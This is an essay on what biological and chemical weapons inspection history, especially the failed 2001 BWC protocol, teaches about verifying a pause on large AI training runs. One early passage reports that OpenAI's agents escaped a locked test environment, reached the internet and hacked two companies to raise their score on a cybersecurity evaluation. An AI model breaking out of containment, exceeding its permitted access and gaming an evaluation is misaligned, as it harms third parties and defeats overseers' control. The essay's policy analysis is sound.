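# Lessons from biological and chemical weapons inspections for verifying an AI pause

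## What a pause would have to verify, and the two treaties compared

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The evidence may be satellite photographs, governments' reports on their own factories, or samples that inspectors take from a pipe. Since the middle of 2026, verification has also become central to the debate over artificial intelligence. Some developers of the most capable AI models want the option of slowing down together, but they have little reason to rely on a competitor's promise to slow down if they cannot check it.

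A pause is an agreement among companies, states or both to halt or cap the training of AI models above a stated size or capability. No such agreement exists, but two weapons treaties raised the similar problem of how to police a technology that thousands of lawful laboratories and factories use every day. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has had inspectors since 1997, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has none.

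### Training runs and the kinds of pause

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, which is a very large set of numbers. Computers give the model examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference. They repeat this over trillions of fragments of text and other data. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a piece of software, and the computers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A run's training compute is the total arithmetic it performs, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

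A large training run requires hardware that inspectors could look for. A high-end AI chip peaks at around 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice sustains perhaps 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is no longer the largest size, would take one such chip about 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers put them in data centres with very fast internal cabling. A cluster of that size draws tens of megawatts.

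Companies use the same chips, often in the same buildings, to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Inspectors therefore can't tell from electricity use alone which of the two a busy data center is doing.

What a verifier would have to establish depends on the kind of pause. Under a complete halt to training above some level, the verifier would have to establish that nobody, anywhere, is doing a large run. A cap on training compute lets developers continue below an agreed number of FLOP, so somebody has to measure their runs. The loosest proposal is a slower pace, under which training continues but companies leave more time for safety work between advances. This proposal lacks a standard for measuring pace. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, ask whether "paced" development would refer to what models can do, to how companies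 allocate computing power, or to how they split resources between selling current models and building new ones. Inspectors would have to check different things under each definition.

### What the calls for a slowdown ask for

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase. The worry is that this trend might end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

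Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, and expects that it would use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its post is more guarded than the call for an industry-wide pause that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic considers a unilateral pause possible immediately but of limited use, since it would mostly change who leads.

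In the post, Anthropic is fairly pessimistic about verification. It thinks even detecting a breach, which is less demanding than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the inputs are general-purpose, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced the company to pause its training and that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

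A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers, who numbered nearly 1,400 by mid-September according to Leicht and Singer, wanted the ability to slow development but did not yet call for a slowdown.

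In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because an extra year or two would let research on controlling the models catch up. He proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

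None of this is a pause in the strict sense. The essay specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the June post, in which his company expected to join a pause that others verifiably joined. The two positions are just about compatible, because the June offer depended on verification systems that nobody has built.

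### Washington and Beijing

President Trump played down the September calls within a day, saying that the United States led China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

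Self-regulation followed. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. In early December each company pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditing safety practice could give outsiders useful experience inside the companies, but it does not slow any company's AI development.

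Beijing answered Amodei more sharply. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see both sides of the American argument as ways of containing China.

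The position had not softened by December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim to make systems trustworthy. Leicht and Singer suspect that the refusal reflects geopolitics more than settled conviction, and that it may change if Chinese companies start to find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Their view has a little support. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries, though a hotline would fall far short of allowing inspectors into data centres.

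Verification is worth working on even while both governments are unwilling, mostly because it takes so long. Leicht and Singer call the science of verifying AI development "nascent", and Anthropic notes that earlier arms control regimes needed decades to build their infrastructure and the trust behind them. The CWC's history offers some encouragement. Diplomats in Geneva worked on it from 1980 to 1992, and Moscow resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. Drafts were ready when the politics changed, though nothing guarantees that the politics of AI will change too.

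### The two treaties

The biological and chemical weapons treaties are a better comparison for an AI pause than the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic gives as its example of successful verification. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles have no civilian use, so any that an inspector found after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. Chips, fermenters and chemical reactors all have civilian uses, so finding one does not by itself show a violation.

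The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 states, may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, nor weapons for delivering them. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty has a small support office in Geneva and no inspection system. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five states hold a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three original sponsors, ran a vast secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to sites, but the United States rejected the text in 2001 and the talks collapsed.

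The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they have. It too defines weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use and in a quantity that fits that use. Nearly every state belongs, but Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed without ratifying. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, which ended in 2023 with the last American munitions. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants.

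### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

The CWC combines three kinds of checking. Each party submits a declaration, which formally reports the sites, materials or activities that the agreement covers. In a routine inspection, inspectors make a planned visit to a declared site to check that the declaration is accurate. A party that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice and can cover any site, declared or not. States supplement these checks with information from their own satellites, intercepted signals and other sources, which diplomats call national technical means.

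The methods depend on one another. Without a declaration, routine inspectors have nothing to compare a site with. Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so a cheat could still work at an undeclared site. Challenge inspections exist to close that gap, but no state has ever requested one.

Dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and forbidden uses, weakens each verification method in a different way. Declarations, for example, have to cover lawful sites that somebody might misuse, whereas a missile treaty can just list missiles. If the drafters set the threshold for declaration low, thousands of harmless firms have to file forms, more than the inspectorate can process, but if they set it high, a cheat can operate just below it.

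The equipment at a plant under routine inspection can suit the declared purpose and the forbidden one equally well. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes and is one chemical step from mustard gas. To tell the uses apart, the inspector needs production records, customer lists or samples, which could expose the company's confidential business information (its trade secrets and commercial data). An inspection that can prove more therefore also puts an honest company at risk of greater losses.

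Challenge inspections are harder still, because the accused party nearly always has an innocent explanation, which may well be true, and the evidence may be gone by the time inspectors arrive. Staff can sterilise a fermenter in hours. A finished training run leaves a file of numbers that fits on a few disk drives, and the chips that produced it go back to commercial use.

AI falls between biological and chemical weapons. Its largest sites are far easier to spot than a biological laboratory, but the banned activity leaves less trace on the equipment than a nerve agent leaves in a reactor. Private companies also own most of the sites and nearly all the secrets, so an agreement between governments would not be enough to get inspectors inside.

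| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Little: a small laboratory may be enough, and a single vial can restart production | Plants, storage tanks, bulk purchases of ingredients, chemical traces in samples | Data centres, chip purchases and power use, but not what the chips compute |
| How far permitted and forbidden work look alike | Almost entirely; purpose and quantity make the difference | Closely for ingredients and equipment; finished agents and filled munitions stand out | Almost entirely from outside; the same chips train models and serve customers |
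| Who owns the sites | Drug companies, universities, hospitals, state defence laboratories | Mostly private chemical firms; states own the weapons stockpiles | Mostly AI and cloud companies; some states |
| Which secrets are at stake | Microbial strains, production methods, biodefence research | Process recipes, customers, output, unrelated military work | Model weights (the trained numbers), training methods, customers' data, military uses |

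## What the biological weapons protocol would have required and how it was rejected

The diplomats who wrote the BWC left out inspections mostly because they could not have agreed on a treaty with them. Talks on banning chemical and biological weapons together had stalled, with the Soviet Union refusing to admit inspectors, and in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. The next year President Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal. His advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for it, so a ban that nobody could check seemed a small risk. Britain's draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports of an attack, but Washington and Moscow left that out of the text they agreed on in 1971. Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol* that members had to police one another with whatever evidence they could gather themselves.

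The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause, but the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect the plant, and Moscow could veto any Security Council investigation. Ten years later a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, that developed weapons. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to the programme, which is the largest known violation of the treaty.

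### From VEREX to the composite text

At the BWC's 1991 review conference, the United States blocked proposals to negotiate a verification agreement, arguing that no international body could verify the ban. As a compromise, it accepted a technical study known as VEREX. In 1992 and 1993, government experts assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to taking samples on site. They found that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, though some might help in combination. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive. Rosenberg, who worked on the issue at the Federation of American Scientists and favoured a protocol, cites the same study in *Allergic Reaction* to support the view that useful measures were available.

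The Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC, but it thought more openness might deter cheating. In 1994 a special conference of members therefore created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol. About 55 states took part, and they could adopt a text only by consensus. Their mandate covered measures to promote compliance, definitions (which Russia insisted on), and trade and scientific cooperation (which developing countries insisted on).

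The group began work in 1995 and from 1997 negotiated over a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked the disputed passages. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that about 1,400 brackets remained by spring 2001. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with a composite text of about 210 pages that replaced the brackets with his own compromises. He told delegates he had meant it to make all of them unhappy.

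### Which facilities states had to declare

Each state would first have declared any offensive programme since 1946 and any defensive work of the previous ten years. After that it would have filed a declaration every April, covering the categories described in *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). A state had to declare every laboratory with the maximum level of biological containment, but a high-containment laboratory only if the working area exceeded 100 square metres and staff had made vaccines there or genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list. It had to declare work with listed agents elsewhere if that work involved certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosols. It also had to declare vaccine plants and some other production sites.

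Tóth used staffing to set the threshold for declaring facilities that work on biodefence, or protection against biological attack. A state would have had to fully declare a facility studying subjects such as virulence or airborne spread if it had more than 15 people or used 15 person-years of effort. Smaller facilities, down to about two people, would have gone on a simple list and received no visits.

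These rules were designed to leave out most of biology. Government surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. Britain, by comparison, had declared more than 550 plants under the CWC.

### Visits and clarification

A small inspectorate would have checked the declarations through randomly selected transparency visits. Tóth capped visits of all kinds at 120 a year worldwide, of which 60 to 90 would be random. No state would receive more than seven random visits in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. The visitors would give notice, could not take samples, and would see only as much of the facility as the host state allowed. According to Rissanen, the visitors' final report could not comment on requests the host had turned down.

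Pearson and colleagues, who supported the protocol, expected all the facilities subject to these visits to receive one "over time". They assumed that states would declare about 2,500 facilities. At 90 visits a year, each would have received a visit every 28 years on average. A cheat who used a declared site for a decade would have faced roughly a 30 per cent chance of any visit.

If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, another state or the inspectorate's director-general could ask for clarification. The state would have 30 days to answer in writing, and meetings would follow if the answer was unsatisfactory. The director-general could then suggest that the state invite a visit. If it didn't do so within 21 days, the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, would take up the matter and could order a visit by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. A state that used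 all its time could delay a compulsory visit for more than seven weeks before the Council even met.

The procedure was weaker still for a facility that a state had failed to declare. The state could choose ordinary consultations and so avoid the process that led to a compulsory visit. Tóth had little room to strengthen this procedure because China, Iran and others opposed clarification visits, which Western governments regarded as the most important on-site measure in the protocol.

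### Investigations of suspected violations

A state that suspected a violation could request a field investigation of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, or a facility investigation of a particular site. The Council's voting rule depended on the charge and on whose territory the inspectors would enter.

| Request | What the Council's vote had to show |
|---|---|
| Alleged attack, on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote against |
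| Alleged attack, on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes against |
| Suspicious outbreak, on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak, on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority votes in favour |
| Suspected facility | Goes ahead only if a majority votes in favour |

The accuser would thus have needed a majority in the cases most like the Soviet one, whereas a CWC challenge inspection starts by default. Surprise was unlikely, because the suspected state would almost certainly have heard about a vote in a council of 51 states. Once inspectors arrived, the state would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would have had the final say on what they could see. The European Union objected that the inspectors could not take samples out of the country.

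Rosenberg thinks a request to investigate Sverdlovsk would have been politically possible, and that Moscow would have had to defy the treaty openly to keep inspectors out. This is less certain than she suggests, because Tóth's rules would have required a majority of the Council to vote against a superpower in the middle of the Cold War. Another reason for doubt is that Russia opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks during the talks, and Ward recalls its delegates repeating the tainted-meat story after Yeltsin had abandoned it.

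### Mahley's statement of 25 July 2001

The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July. Its deadline was the next review conference, in November. Over the first two days, delegates speaking for more than 50 states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On the third, Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The State Department's International Information Programs published his full statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

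Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would not raise confidence in compliance and would do little to deter cheating. Officials in Washington had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley blamed the model the negotiators had borrowed from the CWC. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit them regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any sizeable facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed all the time. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random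 sample of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley thought were the least likely to cheat.

He saw no acceptable scope for biodefence declarations, because broad ones would reveal American weaknesses and narrow ones would let a cheating state hide work in a facility it did not have to declare. Commercial firms faced a similar dilemma. Competitors could learn a good deal from a plant's layout or capacity, but a firm that used its right to withhold such information might look guilty.

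The remaining objections were political. Mahley said the text broke conditions that the US Senate would set for ratification, though he did not list them. Some governments wanted the West to give up its existing export controls in return for the protocol. Others wanted definitions that would narrow the BWC's ban, or limits on investigating outbreaks. An American official said the text had 37 problems.

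### The attempt to end the mandate

Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* recounts that they spent the rest of the session on a report of their work, but couldn't agree on that either because they were divided over whether to blame Washington.

That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. President Bush responded on 1 November with his own proposals, including national criminal laws against biological weapons work, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of ethics for scientists. When the review conference opened on 19 November, Under Secretary of State John Bolton named countries that Washington believed were violating the BWC. He said the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor". Pearson,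 Dando and Sims (2002) note in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that Bolton did not answer when a journalist repeatedly asked whether the United States would take these charges to the treaty's consultation procedure, as Cuba had done with a complaint in 1997.

On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. No other country agreed, and the conference was suspended for a year. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that European diplomats said the proposal came without warning, and one called it sabotage. A State Department official countered that the conference was already failing over how to describe non-compliance. Both accounts are probably partly true, since Iran and others had been resisting the American wording on violations.

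The mandate legally remains in force. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) specifies that this newer group, which members set up to strengthen the convention, does not affect the mandate. Compliance and verification are back on the agenda, but only a few delegations wanted to restart from the old texts when the Working Group met in 2023, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network that reports on the meetings.

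### Would the protocol have improved verification?

Part of the dispute came from two meanings of "verify". Rosenberg explains that American officials called a treaty verifiable if they could detect a violation, with high confidence, before it became a military threat. Nobody had promised that the protocol would meet this standard, and Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States never expected it to. The aim, he said, was to make cheating harder by making facilities more open. At the time, he thought the visits would have real value and a manageable effect on American sites. The designers of an AI pause will have to choose between the same two standards, because detecting every forbidden training run in time requires far more access than making such runs riskier to attempt.

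Mahley's 2001 statement went further and denied that the protocol would raise confidence or deter cheats to any useful degree. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) reply in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that he compared the text with perfect verification when he should have compared it with the BWC alone. Under the BWC, states send voluntary reports, many of them patchy, and no one has a right to question them or visit a site. Compulsory declarations with even occasional visits would improve on that. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the gain would have been worth the risk to secrets.

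Their answer on the number of sites is also fairly strong. The negotiators never meant to list every laboratory, only the most relevant ones. The CWC doesn't cover every plant either, since it exempts plants that make less than set amounts of a chemical, and plants that could make it but don't.

Whether a short list is useful depends on how a state would cheat. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who expected a government to prefer a commercial plant as cover for buying equipment and materials. If it had to declare that plant, it would probably move the weapons work to a secret site, which is harder to supply and to hide. But Ward notes that a single room of ordinary equipment can produce enough agent for a devastating attack. A state also no longer needs a stockpile, because it can take over a legitimate factory and grow large amounts from starter cultures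 within days. The protocol might have hampered a programme on the Soviet scale, with its dozens of institutes, but a small programme could have avoided it easily.

Pearson and colleagues argue that a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to join, which weakens their own case. If they are right, inspectors would mostly visit honest countries, as Mahley complained. Their assumption is doubtful anyway, because the Soviet Union helped sponsor the BWC while preparing to break it. But the BWC had no inspections, so the Soviet Union risked little by joining, and it might have hesitated over a treaty that had them.

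Rosenberg replies more sharply that American negotiators had caused much of the text's weakness. They had insisted on exempting many biodefence facilities, banning sampling during visits and letting the host control access. They had also reduced the purpose of the random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to "increasing confidence" in their consistency. Her evidence that stronger visits would have worked is thinner. Other countries reported to the group on 12 trial visits, and all found that visits could build confidence without exposing secrets. But she mentions no trial in which the hosts tried to hide weapons work, and without one nobody could know how well visitors would detect cheating.

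Ward, writing three years later, defends the American decision on different grounds. He was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he is not a neutral source, but he documents his case closely. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had called for a return to the rolling text. Russia and China wanted to delete the provisions for investigating suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Ward concludes that, because adoption required consensus, the talks would have ended in failure or in a harmful agreement whatever the United States did.

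The protocol faced real obstacles, but Ward goes too far in saying that it failed "inevitably". Rissanen, who followed the May session in Geneva, saw the reluctant states begin to comment on Tóth's text and Iran offer to discuss it, though the two sides remained very far apart on export controls. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that by late July the United States was the only participant that did not support the protocol. Some participants may have found it easy to support once everyone expected the United States to refuse. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, maintained that the Clinton administration would have embraced the text.

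### What inspectors found in Iraq

Mahley's boldest claim was that even the most intrusive inspections would yield nothing useful. Iraq had already undergone inspections almost that intrusive. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to see that it did. UNSCOM's teams could go anywhere without notice, question staff, copy documents, install cameras and fly over the country.

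When biological inspections began in August 1991, Iraqi officials admitted only to a small research effort. They said Al Hakam, a remote plant south-west of Baghdad, made animal feed. Its fermenters were equally suited to making animal feed and anthrax. The best clue came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Officials said it was for hospitals, but Iraq's hospitals used only a tiny fraction of that amount, and about 17 tonnes were missing.

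Under this pressure Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it still denied having put them into weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August, officials acknowledged filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year. The record supports Rosenberg's summary that the inspectors quickly saw what didn't match a site's stated purpose but took much longer to find hard proof.

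Inspectors can therefore learn something useful in biology, contrary to Mahley's view, though he was right that they would not learn everything. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological agents in 1991, and UNSCOM could never confirm the amounts. The doubt lasted until the American-led invasion of 2003, after which search teams found no biological stockpiles.

The success in Iraq depended on conditions that a voluntary agreement can't reproduce. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions that the Security Council would not lift until the inspectors were satisfied. Refusing access could bring air strikes, and governments gave UNSCOM intelligence about what to look for. The inspectors could keep returning to the same plants for years, yet they still needed four years and the help of a defector to uncover the weapons program. Members of the BWC protocol would have joined by choice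 and could have withdrawn. During a transparency visit, a state with a plant like Al Hakam could have shown the fermenters and withheld the purchase records, and the visitors could not have mentioned the refusal in their final report.

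## Who opposed the biological protocol and what they wanted kept secret

American drug companies and defence agencies had asked for the right to withhold information from visiting inspectors, which would also have protected a plant like Al Hakam. They expected foreign inspectors in their buildings, where they kept valuable secrets unrelated to any weapons programme. Several other governments wanted the protocol to end restrictions on trade in biological equipment, but the United States and its allies were determined to keep them. Most European governments wanted stronger inspections than the text offered.

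### Drug and biotechnology companies

Companies engineer bacteria or yeast to produce drugs such as insulin, then spend years learning how to grow the organism and purify the product. The organism carries the instructions for making the product and copies itself, so an inspector who took a sample could take much of the business's value. Copying an AI model's weights would give away the model in a similar way. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, mentions a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin. Congress took up the argument in a 1999 bill. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a joint paper by industry and arms control scientists, quotes the bill's warning that losing a single strain during monitoring could cost billions.

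The main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), endorsed the aims of the BWC in May 1996 and set out its own terms in a white paper. Besides the loss of secrets, it feared that news of inspectors looking for germ weapons at a vaccine plant could hurt the owner's reputation even if they found nothing. PhRMA's Gillian Woollett also worried that hostile states would request visits to harass American firms, perhaps in retaliation for an inspection of their own sites.

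The final text gave the industry part of what it wanted.

| What PhRMA asked for in 1996 | What Tóth's text contained in 2001 |
|---|---|
| No inspections except to investigate an alleged violation | Up to 120 visits a year worldwide, without sampling |
| Three quarters of the Executive Council must approve an investigation | A simple majority must approve the investigation of a facility |
| The company decides what is proprietary and what inspectors may learn | The host state decides what visitors and investigators may see |

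PhRMA's best argument, which Mahley would later make too, was that routine visits would mostly burden the honest. Companies would still have to admit inspectors who could show probable cause. Rosenberg counters that drug companies already put up with far more intrusive inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration and by countries that import their medicines. That is true, but passing one of those inspections allows a company to sell its drugs in that country, and a visit under the protocol offered no such reward.

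### The Russian visit to Pfizer

The industry was also wary because of a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in February 1994. The visit resulted from Western suspicions about Biopreparat, the network that Pasechnik had described. Under pressure from Washington and London, Mikhail Gorbachev let American and British teams into four Soviet facilities in January 1991, but their hosts kept them out of key areas. Soviet officials toured former American weapons sites that October.

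In September 1992 the three governments formalized the exchange in a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and video recording. The governments promised to respect proprietary information but had yet to agree on the principles for doing so. The Western governments needed access to civilian sites in Russia because Biopreparat's institutes were officially civilian. In return, they had to offer access to civilian sites in their own countries, which belonged to private companies.

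The Russians chose Pfizer, which had taken over a former US Army plant near Terre Haute, Indiana, to make antibiotics. The Army had built the plant during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, but the war ended before it produced any. A plant built for anthrax and run by a company skilled in fermentation was, at least on paper, the closest thing in America to a Biopreparat institute. The Russians also asked to see Pfizer's main research centre in Groton, Connecticut.

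The State Department coordinated the Indiana visit and handled it poorly. Pfizer had to open its plant to the Russian officials even though it was not a party to the agreement. The ground rules were apparently still unsettled eight months after the visit. David Franz, who took part in the American visits, recalls in a conversation published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that negotiators in Moscow were bargaining in October 1994 over how many laboratories and inspectors to allow and "what can you cover up".

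The visit also led to little access in Russia. American and British teams went to four more sites there in 1993 and 1994, but their hosts again kept them out of suspicious areas. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the process.

PhRMA published its white paper that same year. Its terms would have prevented a repeat of nearly every part of the Pfizer visit, since inspectors would have needed an allegation, evidence to support it and the company's consent to see anything proprietary. The companies would probably have asked for strong protection anyway because their strains were valuable. But the visit made them distrust the officials who would escort the next team, and that distrust was harder for the negotiators to fix than a clause on sampling.

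### Biodefence laboratories and military secrets

The Pentagon had its own reasons to limit declarations. Susan Koch, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, explained them at a congressional hearing in September 2000 (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). The United States planned to spend well over $5 billion on chemical and biological defence from 2002 to 2007. A full account of that work would show an enemy which agents American troops could not yet detect or treat. Many biodefence laboratories also shared a site with unrelated secret work. American negotiators objected when Britain proposed that states also describe the buildings near a declared laboratory.

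These are serious concerns, but Koch did not think they ruled out a protocol. She counted 270 inspections and monitoring rotations at Defense Department sites under the CWC and knew of none that had disclosed sensitive information. The biological visits that the United States then supported would be fewer, shorter and less intrusive. She was confident that the American position would protect military secrets at least as well as the CWC did, and at lower cost.

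Some of the work was more awkward than Koch's testimony suggested. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to produce a genetically modified strain of anthrax. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the secret projects were attempts to improve American defences but raised questions about their legality under the BWC. The treaty bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, so whether a device counts as a test model or a weapon depends on the builder's intention. The Nevada plant would have looked to an inspector much like a small weapons plant. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need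 to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

Russia's proposals would have protected military secrets more directly. Russia wanted precise definitions and set quantities of each agent, below which inspectors would presume that a facility was complying. The argument was that inspectors need an objective standard. Most delegations replied that how much of an agent is lawful depends on its use. Ward recalls a Canadian delegate asking whether the Soviet Union had broken the BWC only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed that anyone weighing a request for an investigation should ignore evidence from defectors, which would have excluded Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat.

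### Export controls

Iran, India, Pakistan and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, cared more about trade than about inspections, and China sided with them. Since the mid-1980s an informal club called the Australia Group has coordinated its members' export controls on dangerous microbes and on equipment such as fermenters and freeze-dryers. Its members, which numbered 30 in 1998, can refuse to sell to a country they suspect of making weapons, even if that country belongs to the BWC.

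Countries subject to export controls had a reasonable complaint. Article X of the BWC promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Yet a developing country that wanted to make its own vaccines could lose a contract because of secret intelligence it had no chance to answer. If it also had to open its laboratories to inspectors, it could fairly ask why suppliers should still treat it as a suspect. India proposed that any party to the protocol could buy controlled items by filling out a certificate stating their use. Under this proposal, a supplier could refuse only if the treaty's organisation had found the buyer in violation.

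Ward describes how Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to enforce such a rule. Members would have to abolish the Australia Group, and a country that was refused an export could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would bind the supplier. To win, the supplier would have to show that the buyer was breaking the BWC, and so might have to reveal its spies and intercepts. It would also have to explain why it hadn't asked for an inspection. If inspectors had already visited and found nothing conclusive, the buyer would claim that they had cleared it.

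Supporters of export controls have the better case because the protocol's visits were so rare and limited that a country could pass them all and still have a weapons programme. Such a programme may depend on imports, as Iraq's did for its growth medium. Suppliers would have given up export controls, one of the few obstacles that worked, in return for a weak assurance.

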